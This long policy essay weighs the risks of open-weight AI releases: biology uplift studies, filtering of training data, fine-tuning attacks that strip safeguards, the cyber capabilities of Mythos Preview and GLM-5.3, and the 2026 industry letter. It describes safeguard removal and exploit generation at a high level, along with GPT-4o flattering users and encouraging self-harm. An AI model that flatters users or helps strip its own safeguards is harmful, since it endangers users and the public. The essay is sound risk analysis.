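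Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that marginal-risk comparisons in general need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. He also cites machine learning professor David Krueger's testimony to Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Wallace and colleagues ended by warning that even small open models might reach the High level if AI kept improving at a similar pace. OpenAI had already treated one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology in July 2025, the month before it released gpt-oss. The strongest open-weight models have probably passed ChatGPT Agent in general ability by now, but it is hard for outsiders to know whether they have also passed it in biology. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper,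 O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found that only OpenAI's reported any test of an altered version.

### What happens when the estimate is wrong

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If someone found a comparable fault there, OpenAI could publish a corrected model, but every existing copy would keep working as before.

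Pre-release tests are also limited because open weights can't be withdrawn once they are released. The gpt-oss study measured what one team could get the model to do in the summer of 2025, but other people will later have better tools and training methods to use on the same weights. With a closed model, the developer can respond by tightening its filters or withdrawing the product. A mistake of the same size therefore does more harm in an open release, which is why Tse and colleagues recommend treating open models as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones.

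They add that most attackers don't need the skill to alter a model, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This is the clearest case of marginal risk turning into real harm, and no developer can withdraw those models.

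### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Companies protect closed models partly with separate filters that screen requests and answers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch such filters off, so its safeguards have to be built into the weights.

The most promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on all the available text and others on text without material related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspect documents. In one version, a small AI classifier then checked the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and kept the harmless ones.

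The filtered models did far worse on questions about the dangerous topics, and no better than chance on one type of question. The team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

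Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. The stricter filter discarded 8 to 9 per cent of the documents, many of them harmless, and removing them might have effects that standard tests miss.

It is less clear how much protection this gives in practice. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would not stop a serious attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than the computing time. The research data and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise.

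Filtering a fact out of a model's training data does not stop the model from using it when someone pastes in a scientific paper or connects the model to a search engine. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. Filtering seems to work for precise technical knowledge but much less well for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. It may be impractical in cybersecurity, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

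OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous biology out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. But Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology ability between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut back in this way. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a great deal, but it is difficult to say which ones because developers rarely publish how much they removed.

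### Making weights hard to alter

Researchers have also tried to train finished models so that later fine-tuning can't restore harmful behaviour. Developers of these methods often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams test the methods, even the best fail within several hundred training steps, and the ones that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

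A newer proposal, *Gradient Immunity* (2026), is to leave most of the weights open for fine-tuning but freeze or encrypt a small part that is critical for safety. It does not address attackers who delete, bypass or replace that part, on the grounds that this costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true, but the attacker in OpenAI's study had at least a million dollars to spend, and only one such attacker has to succeed and publish the result.

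Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems, from choosing training data to tracking models after release. The table shows how they assess some methods that developers have hardly begun to use.

| Method | Intended benefit | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a few layers of the model on the developer's servers | The developer can watch how people use the model | Attackers can rebuild small missing parts, and answers take longer |
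| Encrypting the model | Nobody can use it without the developer's help | Works only for models with tens of millions of weights |
| Tying the model to approved chips | It runs only on certified machines | Users need specialised, secure hardware |
| Hiding an identifying mark in the weights | Investigators can recognise copies | Common changes, including fine-tuning, can erase it |
| Tracing which model another descends from | Researchers can follow a model's spread | One large hosting site would need millions of comparisons |

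The first three are forms of restricted access. Casper and colleagues suggest them as stages before a full release, which would give a developer time to notice problems while it can still act on them.

### Small steps that add up

The most serious objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each one can look harmless compared with the last while the total danger keeps rising. This can happen because each released model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Suppose each new open model is 3 per cent more useful to an attacker than the best one before it. No single release would stand out, especially as some scores in the gpt-oss study were uncertain by several percentage points. But after 24 releases, the best open model would be twice as useful to an attacker as the best one at the start.

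Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small steps does not carry open models to a High level unnoticed. A fixed limit would prevent this, but a developer achieves very little by holding back a model if an equally capable one is already free to download. The marginal-risk test is right for that developer's own release, yet if every developer uses it, nobody is responsible for the total risk.

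The test's flaw is that it measures what one release adds to the danger with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, whereas a pause is meant to change everyone's behaviour at once. Evidence that gpt-oss added little to the danger is therefore a fair defence of OpenAI's decision to release it in August 2025, but weak evidence against a common limit on all open releases or on development.

Defenders of open release reply that closed models are not secure either. Users trick them into answering harmful requests, and some companies sell a fine-tuning service that customers can use to weaken the safeguards. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe when estimating how much risk an open one adds.

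This is a good reason to think that opening a model adds less danger than it seems to. But it adds less because the existing danger is greater, so a supporter of a pause could cite the same facts.

### A laboratory test with novices

All these estimates depend on whether a model's knowledge helps people do anything dangerous in practice. A model that scores well on written tests may not help much, because laboratory work takes manual skill and judgement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question so far. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them the internet alone and the other half the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters off. For eight weeks the participants worked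 without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells (69 per cent against 55), although this difference could be due to chance. They also tended to get further through the procedures before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

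The researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Because there were so few successes, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one.

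A moderate effect could still matter if many people try. If, for illustration, 100 people each had a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a dangerous pathogen, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 10 per cent. If each person were 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to 13 per cent. If each were 2.62 times as likely, the top of the range, it would rise to 23 per cent.

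Participants in the trial could use several models, including o3, which the altered gpt-oss roughly matched on SecureBio's biology tests. The trial therefore suggests that gpt-oss would have given a typical novice only modest help in 2025, and it supports OpenAI's decision better than the written tests do.

The trial is weaker evidence about later releases. Hong and colleagues say their results are not a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill at using them were improving. Their participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and many never sent a model a picture of their work. But the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. To defend an open release today with such a trial, a developer would need to repeat it with a current model, altered as OpenAI altered gpt-oss, and with participants who know how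 to use the model.

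## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: restricted release followed by open release

Hacking is easier to study than biology because researchers can let a model attack real software on an isolated machine without hurting anyone. Two models released in 2026 also provided something close to a natural experiment on open release. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability, only to defenders it had chosen. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model of similar ability, and anyone could download it about two weeks later.

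The comparison is confounded because defenders had almost five months to prepare before the open release and other strong models came out in between. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been open from the start.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to defenders |
| 22 May | Anthropic says the defenders have found more than 10,000 serious flaws |
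| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, an open-weight model about four months behind in hacking |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights |
| End of August | Z.ai releases the weights |
| 29 September | Anthropic publishes a comparison of the two models |
| October | A wave of critical software flaws becomes public |
| 24 November | Britain's cyber agency reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks |
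| 5 December | The FBI warns of AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure |

### Why Anthropic held the model back

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone misuse a piece of software, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of it. Many security workers can find vulnerabilities, but turning one into a reliable exploit used to take rare skill. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's ability to do this as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model. It could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. The paper adds that the strongest model in February could hardly write an exploit, even in simulations with most defences switched off.

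Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, a form of structured access in which about 50 organisations that maintain important software used the model to search their own code. The company offered them $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards against misuse.

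Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a big jump in the ability to exploit vulnerabilities. Both could be right, because Schneier's claim was about finding vulnerabilities, not exploiting them. Epoch AI also traced part of the dispute to people who had tested an earlier version of the model.

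### What defenders found and what they fixed

The partners used their head start to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

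Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, where volunteers often do the work. Anthropic ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities as serious. By late May, human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious, so the model was usually right that a vulnerability existed but often overrated its severity.

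By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Most of the usual 90-day repair period remained, and the count probably missed some fixes. But maintainers were also overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

The later figures are no better. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public records in September, nearly five months after the project began. (His employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities.) Anthropic then had 26,153 findings but had entered only 2,736 in its disclosure ledger, which marked 202 as fixed. Its dashboard listed 421 fixes, or 1.6 per cent of the findings, and Garrity could not reconcile that number with the ledger.

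That percentage understates the project's results. Many findings were minor, and the records track reports Anthropic sends to other people's projects, so they leave out most of what companies fixed in their own code. Companies can patch their own code quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, customers used an ordinary public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

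Garrity also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. So the head start was a big help to organisations with the staff to change their own software, but much less help to projects that had to wait for a reviewer, then a report, then a volunteer with time to fix the flaw.

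### How close GLM-5.3 came

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models like Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months. It took about three.

GLM-5.3's attack skills seem to have surprised Z.ai as well. According to Tabbit, an online summary of the launch, the company had added training in finding vulnerabilities and expected the model to improve only at that. As training grew, GLM-5.3 also got better at the later steps of an attack. This is a problem for any policy that would permit defensive training but forbid offensive training.

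Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Vetted security partners examined the model during that time. Z.ai therefore gave defenders early access, as Anthropic had, but for two weeks rather than months. It then released the weights under a licence with hardly any conditions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

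Anthropic published its comparison a month later. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open models as dangerous. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent), and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). The difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

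Results on another benchmark support the same conclusion. *ExploitGym* gives a model an input that triggers a known vulnerability and asks it to develop a working exploit. *ExploitGym* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks (17 per cent). Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 130 tasks with a six-hour limit. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says Z.ai used 869 of the tasks, which gives a success rate of 15 per cent. The conditions differed, so the comparison is rough.

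The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published its own assessment on 17 September. Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had seen from an open model.

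GLM-5.3 roughly matched the leading closed models of April, but it trailed the best ones available at its own release. In the ExploitGym results that Z.ai published, Fable 5 solved 247 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293. GLM-5.3's safeguards gave little protection, since Anthropic's testers got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts.

### Lambert's reply and the attacks of the autumn

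Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in early October that the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August had not done visible harm, since he saw little public evidence that much had changed more than a month later. GLM-5.3 is nearly equal to Mythos Preview, so its release should have done visible harm if Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release in April. Lambert also said that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more incidents, but thought they would come from existing problems accelerating rather than from a new kind of danger.

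That was a fair challenge to some of what people had said in April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, for example, had predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model.

So many critical vulnerabilities emerged in October, in PHP and GitLab among others, that people in the industry began to call it "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it. But he was "nervous about it", and he conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software.

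Later reports were worse. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

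So Lambert was wrong that little had changed, or at least spoke too early. His view that open models would speed up attacks without transforming them has held up better, and it is close to the British agency's description. But an attack on a power company can do great damage without being novel. Attackers had targeted critical infrastructure by December, though that does not mean they crippled it.

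It is hard to say how much of this rise comes from open models, but some evidence points to them directly. A security consultant told Axios that in June, before GLM-5.3 existed, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing GLM-5.2 as a tool (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The British agency also said that attackers were using cheap open models. However, it mentioned people who illicitly resell access to other models too, and they must account for some of the rise.

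Other parts of the autumn's trouble began with closed models. Researchers found the PHP flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and did so to get them fixed, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). In Japan, people suspect that AI was used in many of the breaches, but that doesn't establish whose AI it was. The dates in the FBI's warning are consistent with the use of GLM-5.3, whose weights had been out for about a month, but they are equally consistent with the use of several other models.

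Blanco's statement that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October was also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The company that runs a closed model may have a record of a criminal's use, but no developer can see a criminal running GLM-5.3 on a rented machine.

The main weakness in Lambert's argument is the order of events. He infers from a quiet September that an open release in April would have been survivable, but by September Mozilla, Cloudflare and dozens of others had spent months fixing the flaws Mythos Preview had found. If September really was quiet, Project Glasswing may have worked, or the danger may never have been as great as Anthropic said. The two releases don't show which explanation is correct.

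### How far open models lag in hacking

Open models are roughly half a year behind closed ones in cybersecurity, according to the best measurements. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on simulated company networks. One of the networks requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

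AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the networks. Open models from most of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. CAISI independently reached a similar result, judging in June that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was like that of a closed model from February.

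AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. GLM-5.3 came very close to doing so that summer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an October estimate, combining many cyber tests, that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind. The delay that mattered to Glasswing's partners was shorter, about 20 weeks from when Mythos Preview was announced to when GLM-5.3's weights were released.

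AISI's simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the intruder, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-run company. On the other hand, the institute made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. It also found them cheaper, with a long attempt on a network costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models.

### What 20 weeks buys

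AISI describes the lag as preparation time. How much that time is worth depends on how fast people repair things, which a simple calculation can show. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in some body of software. Defenders fix the same number each week, and attackers get an equally good model 20 weeks after the defenders do. Count one unit of exposure for every flaw that stays open for a week while attackers have the model. If defenders fix r flaws a week and have a head start of d weeks, total exposure is

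(1,000 − r × d)² / (2 × r)

| Flaws fixed per week | Still open when attackers get the model | Exposure with no head start | Exposure with 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 900 | 100,000 | 81,000 |
| 20 | 600 | 25,000 | 9,000 |
| 50 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |

The same 20 weeks removes all the exposure for a fast team but only about a fifth of it for a slow one. Mozilla is closer to the fast team in the bottom row, while an open-source project with two overworked volunteers is closer to the slow team in the top row.

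Project Glasswing's records suggest that much of the open-source world is nearer the top. Anthropic's higher count of 421 fixes averages about 20 a week over the first five months, across all the projects it had scanned. In May, Anthropic estimated that its scans had found nearly 3,900 flaws that reviewers would confirm as serious. At that rate, fixing them would take almost four years. The pace may well have risen since, but a few more months of delay would not have been enough to clear a backlog that large.

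### Three policies for one model

Immediate open release would have given everyone the strongest tool in April. Joshua Saxe (2026) makes the best case for something like it in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have many more chips, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before anyone else sees it. He adds that skilled attackers could already break into any organisation they liked, so they have less to gain. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai made a related point about fairness, wanting small security teams and open-source developers to have the tools that a few closed companies controlled.

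These are good arguments for giving more defenders access, but open release would have to nearly triple the rate of repair to make up for the lost head start. If defenders fix 20 flaws a week, a 20-week head start leaves an exposure of 9,000. Without the head start, they would have to fix about 56 a week to do as well. That might happen if most defenders lacked a good model, but at Glasswing the shortage was of people to check reports and write patches, and open release does not supply them. Even if skilled attackers have little to gain, unskilled ones have a great deal, which fits the British agency's picture of cheaper and more persistent attacks.

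Anthropic followed a policy of giving defenders access first. Its main strength is that Mozilla and others fixed hundreds of flaws before a comparable open model existed. Its main weakness is that a private company chose the partners and everyone else had to wait. The policy also worked only as long as nobody else released a similar model, which Anthropic could not control. A regulator who wanted to give defenders a longer head start would need other developers, including Chinese ones, to follow the same policy.

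The case for halting development is stronger if the halt covers Z.ai as well as Anthropic. If Anthropic alone had stopped in April, Z.ai might still have reached the same ability in August, and defenders would have had only Z.ai's two weeks of warning. That is the worst outcome considered here. If Z.ai had stopped too, defenders could have spent the time fixing flaws that existing models could already find. This would have helped because safety was limited by how quickly people could repair flaws. The 2,100 patches made with Opus 4.7, for example, did not require Mythos Preview.

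However, stronger models find vulnerabilities that weaker ones miss. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities while testing Mythos Preview on one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai's list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects includes some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). A halt would have postponed the danger from these flaws until somebody found them by other means or development resumed, whereas a head start for defenders removes some of it.

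Judging from this one case, giving defenders access first looks better than immediate open release or a pause by one company. Whether it is better than a pause that everyone observes depends on how many dangerous flaws only the stronger model could find, and nobody has published that number for software as a whole.

### The race after a fix is published

The calculation leaves out the fact that fixing a flaw can help attackers. A patch shows which lines of code changed, and a skilled reader can work backwards from the change to the flaw. Users are therefore more exposed than before until they install the update, an interval known in security as the patch gap.

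Publishing a patch used to be fairly safe because few people could quickly work back from it to the flaw it fixed. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits for 8 of them. Given 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

Open models can now do some of this as well. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and obtained working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to visit a website for it to steal files from their computer. Lambert points out that the attacker still has to set up the website and get people to visit it, but luring people to malicious websites was never the hard part, and criminals have been doing it for decades.

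A large batch of fixes is safest before attackers have a model like GLM-5.3, because afterwards each published patch can help them find the flaw it fixes. Large-scale repair like Mozilla's was therefore worth more in April than it would be in October. A head start also has to last until the updates reach the last important machine, not just until programmers finish the patches. The programmer's blog jyn.dev, which agreed with Anthropic's warning but noted the company's financial motive, likewise called deploying the fixes the hard part that remained.

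Some machines are never updated. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning about older security cameras, door-entry systems and building controls, which owners often forget they have and seldom update. A five-month delay gives these devices almost no protection, and a five-year delay might not give them much more. Owners can disconnect or replace them, which costs money but doesn't depend on AI.

Four facts would settle most of the argument over a model like Mythos Preview: how long an attacker takes to turn a flaw or a patch into an exploit, how long defenders take to get a fix onto working machines, how many more fixes wider access would produce, and how soon another developer will release an equal model. Developing an exploit now costs $1,000 and probably takes little time. The wait for an equal model is about half a year or less. The speed of patching and the number of extra fixes vary enormously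 between organisations, and these are the two that governments and companies can change. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) had already argued, before any of these models existed, that AI does not inherently favour attack or defence and that decisions about development and release can shift the balance.

### Why biology may come out differently

Open models trail closed ones by a similar margin in biology. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the delay helps less in biology because defenders can do much less with the time.

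In software, attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, and finding a flaw is much of the work of fixing it, but learning how to make a virus more dangerous does not produce a vaccine. Companies can send a fix to millions of browsers such as Firefox in days, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Even an excellent vaccine leaves some people unprotected, just as some neglected security cameras never get software fixes.

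Victims of a hack can also often restore their systems afterwards. For software, Lambert roughly recommends accepting more incidents in exchange for faster learning. That policy makes little sense if the first incident might be a pandemic.

Attackers also have a harder time, since few novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues managed the laboratory work, with or without AI. That difficulty makes an attack less likely at present, but it would not speed up the defence if one succeeded. A delay would still be useful if governments used it for measures such as stockpiles, better ventilation and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, most of which take years. Giving vaccine researchers a model 20 weeks early would be a good idea, but they could not benefit from it in the way Mozilla did.

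## Kimi K3 and the 2026 industry letter for open weights: does open release spread power?

The main drawback of open release is added misuse. Many supporters accept it because they expect open models to prevent concentration of power. In July 2026, after a Chinese company launched a model called Kimi K3, the largest American technology companies argued publicly about whether open models have that effect.

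### Kimi K3 and the talk of restrictions

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (programming the parts of a website that users see). No Chinese model had done that before. Moonshot uploaded the full weights on 27 July (Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026), so most of the quarrel took place before outsiders could download the model.

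American officials quickly accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "Open source is not open season on American IP," according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Moonshot denied the charge, and Lambert doubted it because Fable 5 had come out too recently for its outputs to be of much use in training K3. The Trump administration nevertheless considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported, and officials floated limits on American companies' use of Chinese models.

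### What the companies asked for

The companies published their open letter on Friday 24 July. Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X, and that 25 companies had signed, including Microsoft and Palantir. Meta also backed it, and Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which gives the full text.

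The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also asked policymakers not to confuse distillation, a common technique, with unlawful copying.

The letter's case for open weights was mostly economic. Its signers argued that open weights let a business adapt an advanced model without training one from scratch, and that they create competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers. They said this keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They admitted that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought it riskier to depend on a few closed models, which can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

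Computing power comes first in the list of requests, which suggests that the signatories did not think free weights were enough.

### Anthropic's two fears

Anthropic did not sign the letter. David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, suggested that Anthropic was using safety to protect its closed-model business, Quartz reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

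Amodei described two "nightmare scenarios". The one that worries him most is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds AI more powerful than America's and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He thought it irrelevant whether such a government publishes its weights, since the most dangerous model may be one it trains in secret. The second is that people use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models have serious alignment problems. He said open weights may be riskier here because they are hard to monitor or withdraw. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

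He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, but he did not agree that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Mandatory testing is not a ban, but it could amount to one for a particular model. Suppose testers found that a new open-weight model could help someone build a biological weapon and that anyone could remove its safeguards. A regulator would have to forbid the release or disregard the test. If the model were closed, its developer could add filters instead. Amodei's denial is accurate, but open developers have reason to expect his rules to fall harder on them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that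 rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones.

Both sides feared concentration of power, the signatories in a few AI companies and Amodei in the Chinese state. Neither side's remedy does much about the other's fear. Open weights do little to offset a stronger model that a military keeps secret, and chip controls, if they work, leave a handful of American companies, including Anthropic, in the lead.

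### What each party stood to gain

Nvidia sells chips, and The State of AI, a news site, pointed out that thousands of companies running their own models would buy more of them than five API providers would. Microsoft sells closed models through its cloud but also hosts open ones there. Meta makes its money from advertising, so cheap models from other companies do it little harm. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accused the signatories of wanting free versions of what they buy while keeping what they sell closed.

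Google and OpenAI have more to lose from open competition, but they gave up little by signing the letter. Both already offer open-weight models while keeping their most capable systems closed, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Anthropic sells closed models and would have gained from a ban on Chinese ones, as Amodei acknowledged. It would also gain from a crackdown on distillation. In June it complained to the US Senate that Alibaba had carried out "the largest known distillation attack" against it.

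Moonshot had its own reasons to release K3 openly. Tech Policy Press explains that open release brings Chinese start-ups attention as they look for investors and staff, and that these companies lack the chips to serve many users while training their next models. After a release, other companies host the model on their own machines, and the K3 licence requires the larger hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

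With money at stake on every side, the number of signatures is poor evidence that the argument for openness is right.

### The balance-of-power argument

The most detailed version of the argument came three years before the letter. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, opposed plans to license the development of advanced models. He argued that people can use any general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, to do harm, so a regulator who insists on safe models must confine the public to a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

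Somebody still has the full model, though, and can fine-tune it, study its weights and use it to build the next one faster. Howard expected this advantage to grow until a few groups were more powerful than any state. He thought those shut out would try to steal the weights or bribe people who had them, so licensing would not even contain the models.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, contrasts two futures. The "Singleton" world has one ultra-powerful AI, and safety depends on how well its makers designed it. In the "Plural" world, almost everyone has powerful AI, and safety comes from checks and balances. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world, but he still prefers it because over-concentration of power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. He puts the burden of proof on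 people who think AI is too powerful for a plural world.

Eiras and colleagues argue more narrowly that, if developers learn to align AGI, open models could help keep corporations and governments in check. Seger argues that open models are a public good. Economists use that term for something, such as a lighthouse, that one person can use without leaving less for others and that it is hard to stop anyone from using. Published weights fit this definition well, but the chips that run them do not. Amodei used the same term, but only for models without dangerous capabilities.

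For open release to prevent dominance, four things have to be true:

1. Lasting dominance through AI is a danger on the scale of misuse or loss of control.
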